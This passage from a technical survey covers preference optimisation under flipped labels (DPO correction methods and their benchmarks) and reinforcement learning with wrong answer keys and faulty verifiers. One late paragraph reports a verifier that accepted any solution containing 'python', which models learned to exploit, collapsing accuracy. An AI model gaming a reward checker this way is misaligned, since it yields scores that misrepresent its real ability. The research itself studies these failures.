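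A reversed label trains the model to prefer the worse answer. If the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 2, a correct label gives a loss of 0.13 and an update strength of 0.12. Reversing the label changes the margin to −2, which raises the loss to 2.13 and the update strength to 0.88, about seven times the strength with the correct label.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability $e$ of being reversed. Their corrected loss is

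$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell_{\text{stated}} - e\,\ell_{\text{reverse}}}{1-2e}$$

where $\ell_{\text{stated}}$ is the DPO loss on the order given in the data and $\ell_{\text{reverse}}$ is the loss on the opposite order. To see why it works, let $A$ be the loss on the true order and $B$ the loss on its reverse. Averaging the numerator over correct and reversed labels gives

$$(1-e)\,[(1-e)A - eB] + e\,[(1-e)B - eA] = (1-2e)\,A$$

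The terms in $B$ cancel, and dividing by $1-2e$ leaves $A$, the loss that clean labels would give.

The correction is right only on average. Since $\ell_{\text{reverse}} = \ell_{\text{stated}} + m$, the corrected loss equals $\ell_{\text{stated}} - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m$. The second term pulls towards the stated order with constant strength, even when that order is wrong. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy also grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

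| Flip rate | Added pull on every pair | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 4.5 | 100 times |
| 49% | 24.5 | 2,500 times |

When the flip rate is near 50%, the method relies on a small difference between large opposing pulls. At a flip rate of 45%, 100 similar pairs have on average 55 correct labels and 45 reversed ones. Chance could easily make the split 50 to 50, and the pulls would cancel out. At exactly 50%, the labels carry no information, so the formula divides by zero.

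A wrong estimate of $e$ also does more harm there. If the true rate is 10% and the user assumes 15%, the average loss becomes $1.07A - 0.07B$. If the true rate is 40% and the user assumes 45%, it becomes $1.5A - 0.5B$, which pushes the model much harder towards ever larger margins.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 models that completed film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled which of two reviews was more positive, and the researchers reversed 40% of these labels. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, reviews from the corrected model scored 0.99, the same as with clean labels, while reviews from ordinary DPO scored 0.88. Label smoothing, which adds $e$ times the reverse loss instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. The test conditions favoured the correction, because the errors were random and the researchers had left out pairs with nearly equal sentiment.

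### A weight for each pair

A single flip rate cannot show which pairs are wrong. RW-DPO, the method that Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) propose in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each pair its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the stated label as

$$P(\text{stated label}) = w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,(1-\sigma(m))$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and a weight of 0 trains on the pair with its preference reversed.

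RW-DPO computes each pair's weight from the model's own margin for that pair, divided by a measure of how widely the margins vary. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless this scaled margin falls below a cutoff, which was −0.85 in the language-model experiment. By the published formulas, a scaled margin of −1 then gives a weight of about 0.90, one of −2 gives about 0.64, and no weight falls below 0.54. With these settings, RW-DPO could remove nearly all of a suspect pair's influence but never reversed a label.

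PLC-DPO, from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), divides each pair among three possibilities: the label is correct, it is reversed, or the answers are tied. It subtracts the average margin from the pair's margin and divides by the standard deviation, which gives $z$. Apart from some starting constants, the three shares are proportional to

$$e^{z/T_1}, \qquad e^{-z/T_1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-|z|/T_2}$$

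The main experiments used softmax temperatures of $T_1 = 0.55$ and $T_2 = 1.15$. With equal starting constants, a pair with $z=1$ gets shares of 91% correct, 2% reversed and 6% tied. Raising $T_1$ to 1 changes these to 78%, 10% and 12%. PLC-DPO uses a pair's shares to weight three losses: one on the stated order, one on the reverse order and one that pulls the margin towards zero. It then combines this weighted loss with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the weighted loss more influence when one of the shares is large.

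Subtracting the average margin can make a label look wrong even when the model agrees with it. If the margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has $z=-0.8$, and PLC-DPO treats it as 85% reversed. RW-DPO does not subtract the average and would leave this pair's weight at 1.

### Similar win rates from different corrections

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI. They reversed between 0% and 30% of the labels at random and used three random seeds for each rate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, with low-rank adapters for two epochs. Each trained model answered 2,000 prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), compared each model's answers with those of DPO models trained on clean labels. The table gives win rates in percent, with ties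 counted as half a win.

| Labels reversed | DPO | Known-rate correction | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

The known-rate correction recovered only part of the loss, even though it was given the true rate. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both stayed above clean-label DPO, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation between seeds.

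Luo and colleagues also measured the share of each method's corrections that fell on reversed pairs. A pair's correction is $1-w$ in RW-DPO and the weight on the reverse order in PLC-DPO. If corrections were spread at random, the share on reversed pairs would equal the flip rate.

| Labels reversed | PLC-DPO correction on reversed pairs | RW-DPO correction on reversed pairs | Reversed pairs that RW-DPO flagged | Precision of RW-DPO's flags |
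|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 30% | 50% |

PLC-DPO was no better than chance at picking which labels to correct. RW-DPO did better, but it missed about 70% of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged as reversed were correct.

The PLC-DPO figures may understate how well the method worked earlier in training, because Luo and colleagues computed them from the final model, which may by then have learned some of the reversed labels. Cho and colleagues' own diagnostics are mixed. With 20% of labels reversed, the reversal share separated wrong from correct labels with an AUC of 0.73 in one test and 0.49 in another, which used what they call hard-pair corruption. With 5% reversed, the AUC in the second test was only 0.29, so reversed labels tended to look less suspect than correct ones.

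A good win rate is weak evidence that a method found the reversed pairs. PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO with corrections that looked random, and both beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. This may be because of the reward model used to judge the win rates, Skywork-Reward-V2, which disagreed with 23% of the labels on 8,000 unmodified UltraFeedback pairs. Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's reversal share predicted these disagreements with an AUC of 0.78. Correcting labels toward the reward model's preferences would raise the win rate whether or not those labels were wrong.

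The amount of training also affects the win rate. A DPO model trained on clean labels for one epoch won 37.8% of comparisons with the two-epoch version. A method that changes the model faster could therefore raise the win rate without identifying any label errors.

### Learning weights without trusted labels

PACMR-DPO uses a small network to learn the weights. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) describe it in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Each answer $y$ has an implied reward, which is $\beta\,r(y)$ in the notation of the margin formula. Training repeats four steps:

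1. The network computes each pair's weight from the difference between the two implied rewards and from their sum.
2. The language model takes a trial step on the weighted DPO loss.
3. The method rewords some prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, and leaves the answers unchanged. If the trial model is at least 60% confident about which answer is better, it should make the same choice for the reworded prompt.
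4. The network adjusts its weights to improve this consistency, and the language model takes its real step.

No step requires trusted preference labels, but a model can be consistent without being correct. For example, a model that has wrongly learned to prefer long answers will tend to choose the longer answer for both versions of a prompt.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot dialogues, with 20% to 40% of the labels reversed at random. GPT-5.1 compared the results with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. Ties do not count as wins in this table.

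| Task | Labels reversed | Mean weight, correct pairs | Mean weight, reversed pairs | Gap | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 61.6% |
| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 61.1% |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 61.1% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 65.1% |
| Dialogue | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 74.0% |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 40.6% |

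The gap shrinks as noise rises because the implied rewards come from a model trained on the same labels, and the rewards for correct and reversed pairs increasingly overlap. In dialogue at 40% noise, the network barely distinguishes the two kinds of pair. However, the win rate does not follow the gap. On summaries, the gap fell by 60% while the win rate hardly changed, and the highest win rate in the table came with one of the smaller gaps.

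Qu and colleagues also trained the weight network on clean preference pairs instead of reworded prompts. This version won slightly more often on summaries at 30% and 40% noise and less often in the other four cases. They suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences.

### Errors that depend on the pair

FA-DPO, proposed by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses the same probability formula as RW-DPO, with $w = 1-\varepsilon$, but estimates the flip probability $\varepsilon$ from features of the pair:

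$$\varepsilon = \sigma(\omega \cdot h + \omega_0)$$

The features $h$ are the mean and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implied rewards. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the coefficients $\omega$ and $\omega_0$. FA-DPO can thus learn a pattern shared by many pairs, such as more frequent label errors on long answers. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5 for a pair, FA-DPO trains on that pair with the preference reversed.

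Xu and colleagues tested this by generating errors with another formula of the same type. They reversed every pair to which the formula gave a flip probability of at least 0.8, and tuned the formula so that between 10% and 40% of the data was reversed. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, a one-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the best earlier method and 47.7% for the known-rate correction, which was slightly worse than guessing.

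Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features in these tests, which made its task harder. But they still generated the errors with the kind of formula that FA-DPO fits, and other error patterns could be harder to learn. When they added no errors, leaving only any mistakes already in the data, FA-DPO improved accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate at about 67%.

Luo and colleagues ran simulations that help explain why random flips are easier to handle. They estimated a preference as a direction in a space of features. When the features were symmetric, random flips weakened the estimated preference but did not systematically change its direction. In another simulation, the features were skewed, and whether a label was flipped depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. RW-DPO's estimate was off by 14 degrees at a flip rate of 10% and by 59 degrees at 40%, compared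 with 9 degrees for clean labels. None of the methods tested recovered the true direction at 40%, but FA-DPO was not among them.

Random flips also affect clear pairs as often as close ones, and errors on clear pairs are easy to spot. In a simulation with errors only on clear pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the errors with a precision of 91%. On close pairs, there is a limit to how accurate any detector can be. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a single label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. Even someone who knew the 73% figure would be wrong 27% of the time about whether the label had been reversed.

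### Disagreement that is not error

A minority preference looks the same as a reversed label when each pair has only one annotator. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. After excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, it found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

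Most of the disagreements had reasonable causes. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. The amount of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement between annotators as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and as signal if the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Reversing a label can correct a mistake, but it erases signal if the label reflects the annotator's beliefs or experience. Removing a few careless annotators is not a complete solution either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency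 varied continuously among annotators in the PluriHarms dataset, with no separate group of bad ones.

PLC-DPO's tie category is meant for such pairs, but its share rose only slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref, the average tie share was 8.1% for pairs where annotators were unanimous, 9.0% where they were divided and 10.0% where most chose a tie. An answer can also be better in one part and worse in another. For this reason, *PORT* (2026) criticises methods that give each pair a single weight, and reweights individual tokens instead.

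### When the measures disagree

Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model's margin favours the chosen answer. The win rate assesses new answers that the model writes. The two can point in opposite directions:

| Study and data | Labels reversed | Method | Preference accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 30% | Label smoothing | 66.9% | 29.9% |
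| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 30% | RW-DPO | 61.2% | 55.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0% | DPO | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 40% | DPO | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, HH_Golden | 0% | DPO | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, HH_Golden | 10% | DPO | 93.5% | 34.1% |

A model can rank two existing answers correctly without writing better ones. This may happen with label smoothing, because at a flip rate of 30% its loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of only 0.85. That margin is enough to rank the pair correctly but may change the model's own answers little. In HH_Golden, the chosen answers are much better than the rejected ones, so even a model whose own answers have become worse can easily tell them apart. Accuracy also depends on the test labels, which can also be wrong.

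Win rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study measures them against a different opponent model. Luo and colleagues used a model trained with DPO on clean labels, while Xu and colleagues used the model before preference training. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, the opponent was trained with DPO on the same labels as the PLC-DPO model. PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 50.0% with the original labels to 72.3% with 30% of the labels reversed, but much of that rise could come from the opponent getting worse.

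The ranking of two methods can depend on how ties are counted. In dialogue with 40% of labels reversed, the known-rate correction won 41.4% of comparisons and lost 19.3%, while PACMR-DPO won 40.6% and lost 16.6%. The known-rate correction ranks higher on wins alone, but PACMR-DPO ranks higher if losses are counted too. Both differences are small for a test with 800 prompts.

Different judges can give different results for the same answers. Cho and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as separate judges to compare PLC-DPO with DPO on 80 prompts. PLC-DPO's win rate was 76.9% with Skywork-Reward-V2 and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. PLC-DPO ranked first with both judges, but two lower-ranked methods swapped places.

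Automatic judges also tend to pick a clear winner where people would not. When most annotators called a pair a tie, an earlier Skywork reward model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% when annotators agreed on a winner. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges also pick winners where people disagree, and that this penalises models for asking for clarification of ambiguous prompts.

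## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning: when the simulated errors were partly correct

Preference training needs a person or a model to judge which answer is better, but in mathematics and programming a simple program can often check answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program called the verifier compares each final answer with an answer key. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The answer key is the label, so a mislabelled example is a problem with a wrong key.

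### How a wrong key acts

Most RLVR studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. If their rewards have a mean of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the advantage of solution *i*, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. The model writes eight solutions, of which five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The table gives their advantages under three answer keys.

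| Key | Solutions ending in 12 | Solutions ending in 15 | Solution ending in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 400 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The key 15 makes the five correct solutions less likely and two wrong ones more likely. The key 400 matches none of the solutions, so every reward equals the group's mean and the problem has no effect on the model. In training on written answers, by contrast, every wrong answer affects the model.

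Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, varying the share of wrong keys. The inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write. The active keys were wrong answers the model had just written, so a match was guaranteed. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

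| Wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8% on mathematics and 27.7% on the other tests. With 90% inactive errors, the remaining 80 correct keys were enough to raise mathematics accuracy by 11 points, whereas 90% active errors left the model worse than before training. At error rates of 50% and 70%, mathematics accuracy differed by less than two points between the two kinds of error.

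With 50% active errors, the small-loss rule reduced mathematics accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%, while selecting problems at random gave 34.8%. Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss in RLVR often means all solutions to a problem received the same reward, so the rule favours problems from which the model learns nothing.

The paper's own method, Online Label Refinement, replaces a key with the model's most common answer only if that answer has been the most common over the course of training and its share of the solutions is rising. With 50% wrong keys, this raised mathematics accuracy to 41.9% for active errors and 44.9% for inactive ones. The supporting theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong key.

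### The claim that incorrect rewards work almost as well

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that correct keys might hardly matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, with five kinds of reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
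| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% for each solution | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong keys were the untrained model's most common answers to the problems where those answers were marked wrong. These keys were therefore active errors, the more harmful kind, yet training on them came within 5 points of training on correct keys.

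Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out skills the model already had, rather than teaching it mathematics from wrong answers. One such skill was reasoning in Python code, which the model wrote but could not run. The share of solutions with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Even without this training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. With random or incorrect rewards, Llama and OLMo models, which lack this skill, mostly improved little or got worse.

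The gains also nearly disappeared on newer problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The February 2026 revision of the paper warns that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Rechecking the wrong answers

Shao and colleagues suspected that many of their wrong answers were close to the correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, drew 20 of the supposedly wrong answers at random and found that eight were correct.

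Some correct answers were counted as errors because the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. Others were because the verifier did not recognise them as another form of the key's answer. In an example from the instructions that Zhu and Kang later wrote for their judge, the question asks whether a certain fraction exists, and the original key gives the fraction, 28/52. A verifier that compares responses with this key would reject the correct answer "Yes".

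They then rechecked the whole dataset:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers it could find for each problem, given the original key.
2. A program called math-verify compared the supposedly incorrect answer with this list.
3. GPT-5 judged the answers that still appeared to be wrong, ignoring differences in format.
4. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the judgements by hand, added any mistakes they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

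The recheck removed 16.4% of the answers and left 12,769 problems. GPT-5 Pro makes mistakes, so some of the removed answers may have been wrong. This does little harm, because removing a wrong answer by mistake shrinks the dataset without adding a correct key to it.

The opposite mistake matters more. The last hand check found no errors in 100 judgements, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But if 16.4% of the original answers had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have contained unusually many correct answers by chance, or some correct answers may remain.

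Researchers don't need this kind of check when they create errors by changing trusted labels, but they do when they use model answers that fail to match a key, because the key or the verifier may be wrong. The problem also occurs outside this dataset. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected solutions were correct.

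A minority of correct keys can have a large effect when most keys are wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, reducing active errors from 90% to 70% raised mathematics accuracy from 21.7% to 35.0%. Shao and colleagues' "100% incorrect" data was at most about 84% incorrect.

### Training on keys that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the rechecked data for three epochs, with 16 solutions per problem, and tested it with greedy decoding (temperature zero). It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct keys, 10.0 points lower on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, and 8.5 points lower on the AMC competitions of 2023 and 2024. The two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so the 10-point difference is six problems.

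In the original study, the gap on MATH-500 between correct and incorrect keys was 5 points. The recheck may not explain all of the increase to 9 points, because the training settings also differed. With the wrong keys, average accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell, while training continued to about 600. Stopping earlier would probably have reduced the loss of accuracy.

A format reward is a more informative comparison because it goes to any solution with a boxed answer, correct or not. Training on wrong keys did about as well as training on the format reward or up to 5.6 points worse, so the model could have gained at least as much from being rewarded only for boxing its answers.

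Random keys were worse. When each key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. A random key is not always inactive, because the model will sometimes write that number by chance. With no correct keys in the data, these accidental matches are the only source of reward, so the result does not necessarily contradict the finding that inactive errors do little harm.

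Zhu and Kang also measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The model trained on wrong keys beat the untrained model only at $k=1$. With more attempts, it was up to 6.1 points worse, while the model trained on correct keys scored highest. Training on wrong keys had therefore made the model less likely to find some correct solutions, which a test with one answer per problem would not show.

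The training records suggest a reason. The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. The model's outputs also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for its existing mistakes and so becomes less likely to try other answers.

Smaller shares of wrong keys did less harm. The average loss rose from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. At 50%, Zhu and Kang tried five algorithms that might cope better than GRPO:

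| Algorithm | Main change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation |
| DAPO | Skips groups in which all rewards are equal, and allows larger increases in probability than decreases |
| TIS | Adds to DAPO a correction for differences between the model that wrote the solutions and the one in training |
| SAPO | Adjusts the limits on how far each update can move the model |
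| PGFC | Corrects the updates for a known error rate |

None of them improved on GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. PGFC failed even though it was given the true error rate.

### Human errors in database queries

Model-written mistakes may not resemble those of human annotators, so Zhu and Kang ran a second test on BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries. They sampled 600 training items. One author proposed a correction for each faulty item, another checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

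They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original items and on the corrected ones. A model earned the reward if its query returned the same result as the key. The test set was 498 items from BIRD, 161 of which a company called Arcwise had separately corrected. Without these corrections, a model that had learned the annotators' mistakes could have scored well by repeating them.

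Training on the original items gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. PGFC, which was given the error rate of 62%, did not consistently help, and its models were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the corrected items. Having two or three people check 600 items improved accuracy more than any of the algorithms did.

### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

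Other studies found RLVR much more tolerant of errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory that helps to explain the difference. They describe a verifier by two rates, the share of correct solutions that it rewards (TPR) and the share of wrong solutions that it rewards (FPR). The quantity that matters is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct solution exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's solution is wrong. In a simplified model of training with learning rate $\eta$, it changes at the rate

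$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Wrong solutions become rarer if $J$ is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average. Rad and colleagues confirmed that the direction changes at $J=0$ by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with simulated verifier errors.

Suppose a verifier rejects 30% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of wrong ones, so that $J=0.5$. When half of the model's solutions are wrong, the model learns at half the speed it would with a perfect verifier. When only 10% are wrong, it learns at about a third of the speed it would with a perfect verifier. According to the theory, it still reaches the same final accuracy, as long as it sometimes writes correct solutions at the start.

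The formula gives quite a different result for wrong keys when one applies it to one problem at a time. No correct solution matches a wrong key, so TPR is 0 and $J$ cannot be positive.

| Error | $J$ on an affected problem | Predicted effect there |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier flips each reward with a probability of 30% | +0.4 | Slower learning |
| Reward depends only on chance | 0 | No systematic change |
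| Wrong key that no solution matches | 0 | No change |
| Wrong key that 40% of wrong solutions match | −0.4 | Wrong solutions become more common |

A verifier that flips rewards at random is still more likely to reward a correct solution than a wrong one on every problem, so the errors average out over training. But a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and more training reinforces that answer. Correct keys on other problems can counteract this, because what the model learns from them carries over to the problems with wrong keys.

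The prediction that random errors never lower the final accuracy is less certain. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it on two small Qwen2.5 models by adding verifier errors and increasing the number of solutions per problem. The accuracy gap remained even with much more computation.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that errors do lower the final accuracy when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts with 30% of its solutions correct and the same verifier with $J=0.5$, their formula gives about 77% correct at a penalty strength of 0.5, compared with nearly 100% under a perfect verifier. At a strength of 0.1, both verifiers lead to nearly 100%. The penalty can therefore explain a lasting loss only if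 it is strong.

### Corrections that assume known, independent error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction, which uses the same idea as the known-rate correction for reversed preferences. If the verifier wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong solutions and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

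If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 30% of correct ones, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.6 and a reward of 0 to −0.4. A correct solution then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any such rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

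The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with Dr. GRPO. AceMath is a reward model that replaces the verifier.

| Model | Source of errors | No correction | Correction | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% accepted, 30% rejected | 65.9 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% accepted, 20% rejected | 59.8 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 70.9 | 73.2 | – |
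| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 52.5 | 59.2 | – |

In the second row, the corrected model did better than one trained without errors, so removing the effect of errors can't be the whole explanation. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all problems, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which is 2 in the example above. Larger updates may themselves help, particularly when a penalty discourages the model from changing.

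The multiplication is also why a correction of this kind cannot repair wrong keys. It makes every update larger without changing its direction, so a solution that matches a wrong key gets an even larger advantage. Repairing the keys would require information about which problems have wrong ones, which a single error rate doesn't contain.

PGFC uses a different formula but also assumes that errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. It can work well when errors fit that assumption more closely. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats and PGFC raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. PGFC's failure with the rechecked wrong keys and the SQL data therefore doesn't show that it fails on verifier errors in general.

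### Which results really conflict

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi concluded that the kind of error affects training more than the error rate. Random errors mainly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when training is short or includes a penalty. Wrong keys drawn from the model's own mistakes reduce accuracy gradually as their share grows. The worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger on any problem. In one experiment, a verifier that wrongly accepted solutions containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

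Ang Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, against 75.9% with no errors, whereas Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. These findings are compatible because the errors differ. Reversing the rewards on a question favours all wrong solutions to it equally, while a wrong key favours one particular answer, often the model's usual mistake. Tolerance also depends on the model, as Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards.

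Online Label Refinement's success is also compatible with the five algorithms' failure. Yang and colleagues added wrong keys to ordinary problems, and the model's most common answer became correct on most of them early in training. Zhu and Kang used problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, so replacing the key with that answer would often leave the key wrong.

Noise models do not explain the gains from random rewards. Training with $J=0$ should produce no systematic improvement, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the limit GRPO puts on changes in probability. They found that clipping can strengthen a model's existing behaviours even when rewards are random. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers. As evidence of memorisation, Gupta and Joshi cite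 a study in which models were shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Neither Qwen's Python habit nor its memory of MATH-500 can fully explain these gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards. The training prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%.

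## Choosing instruction data: benchmark suites, random baselines and decoding settings

Instruction data, the requests and written answers that teach a language model to act as an assistant, seldom has a standard as clear as that for a mathematics answer key, which is either right or wrong. When a request is open-ended, there is no sharp line between a mislabelled answer and a low-quality one. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, give the example of a request for a funny blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping in a hammock, without the word "sleep". Many different posts would satisfy it. A post of 380 words breaks a rule, but one that follows every rule and isn't very funny is not exactly wrong.

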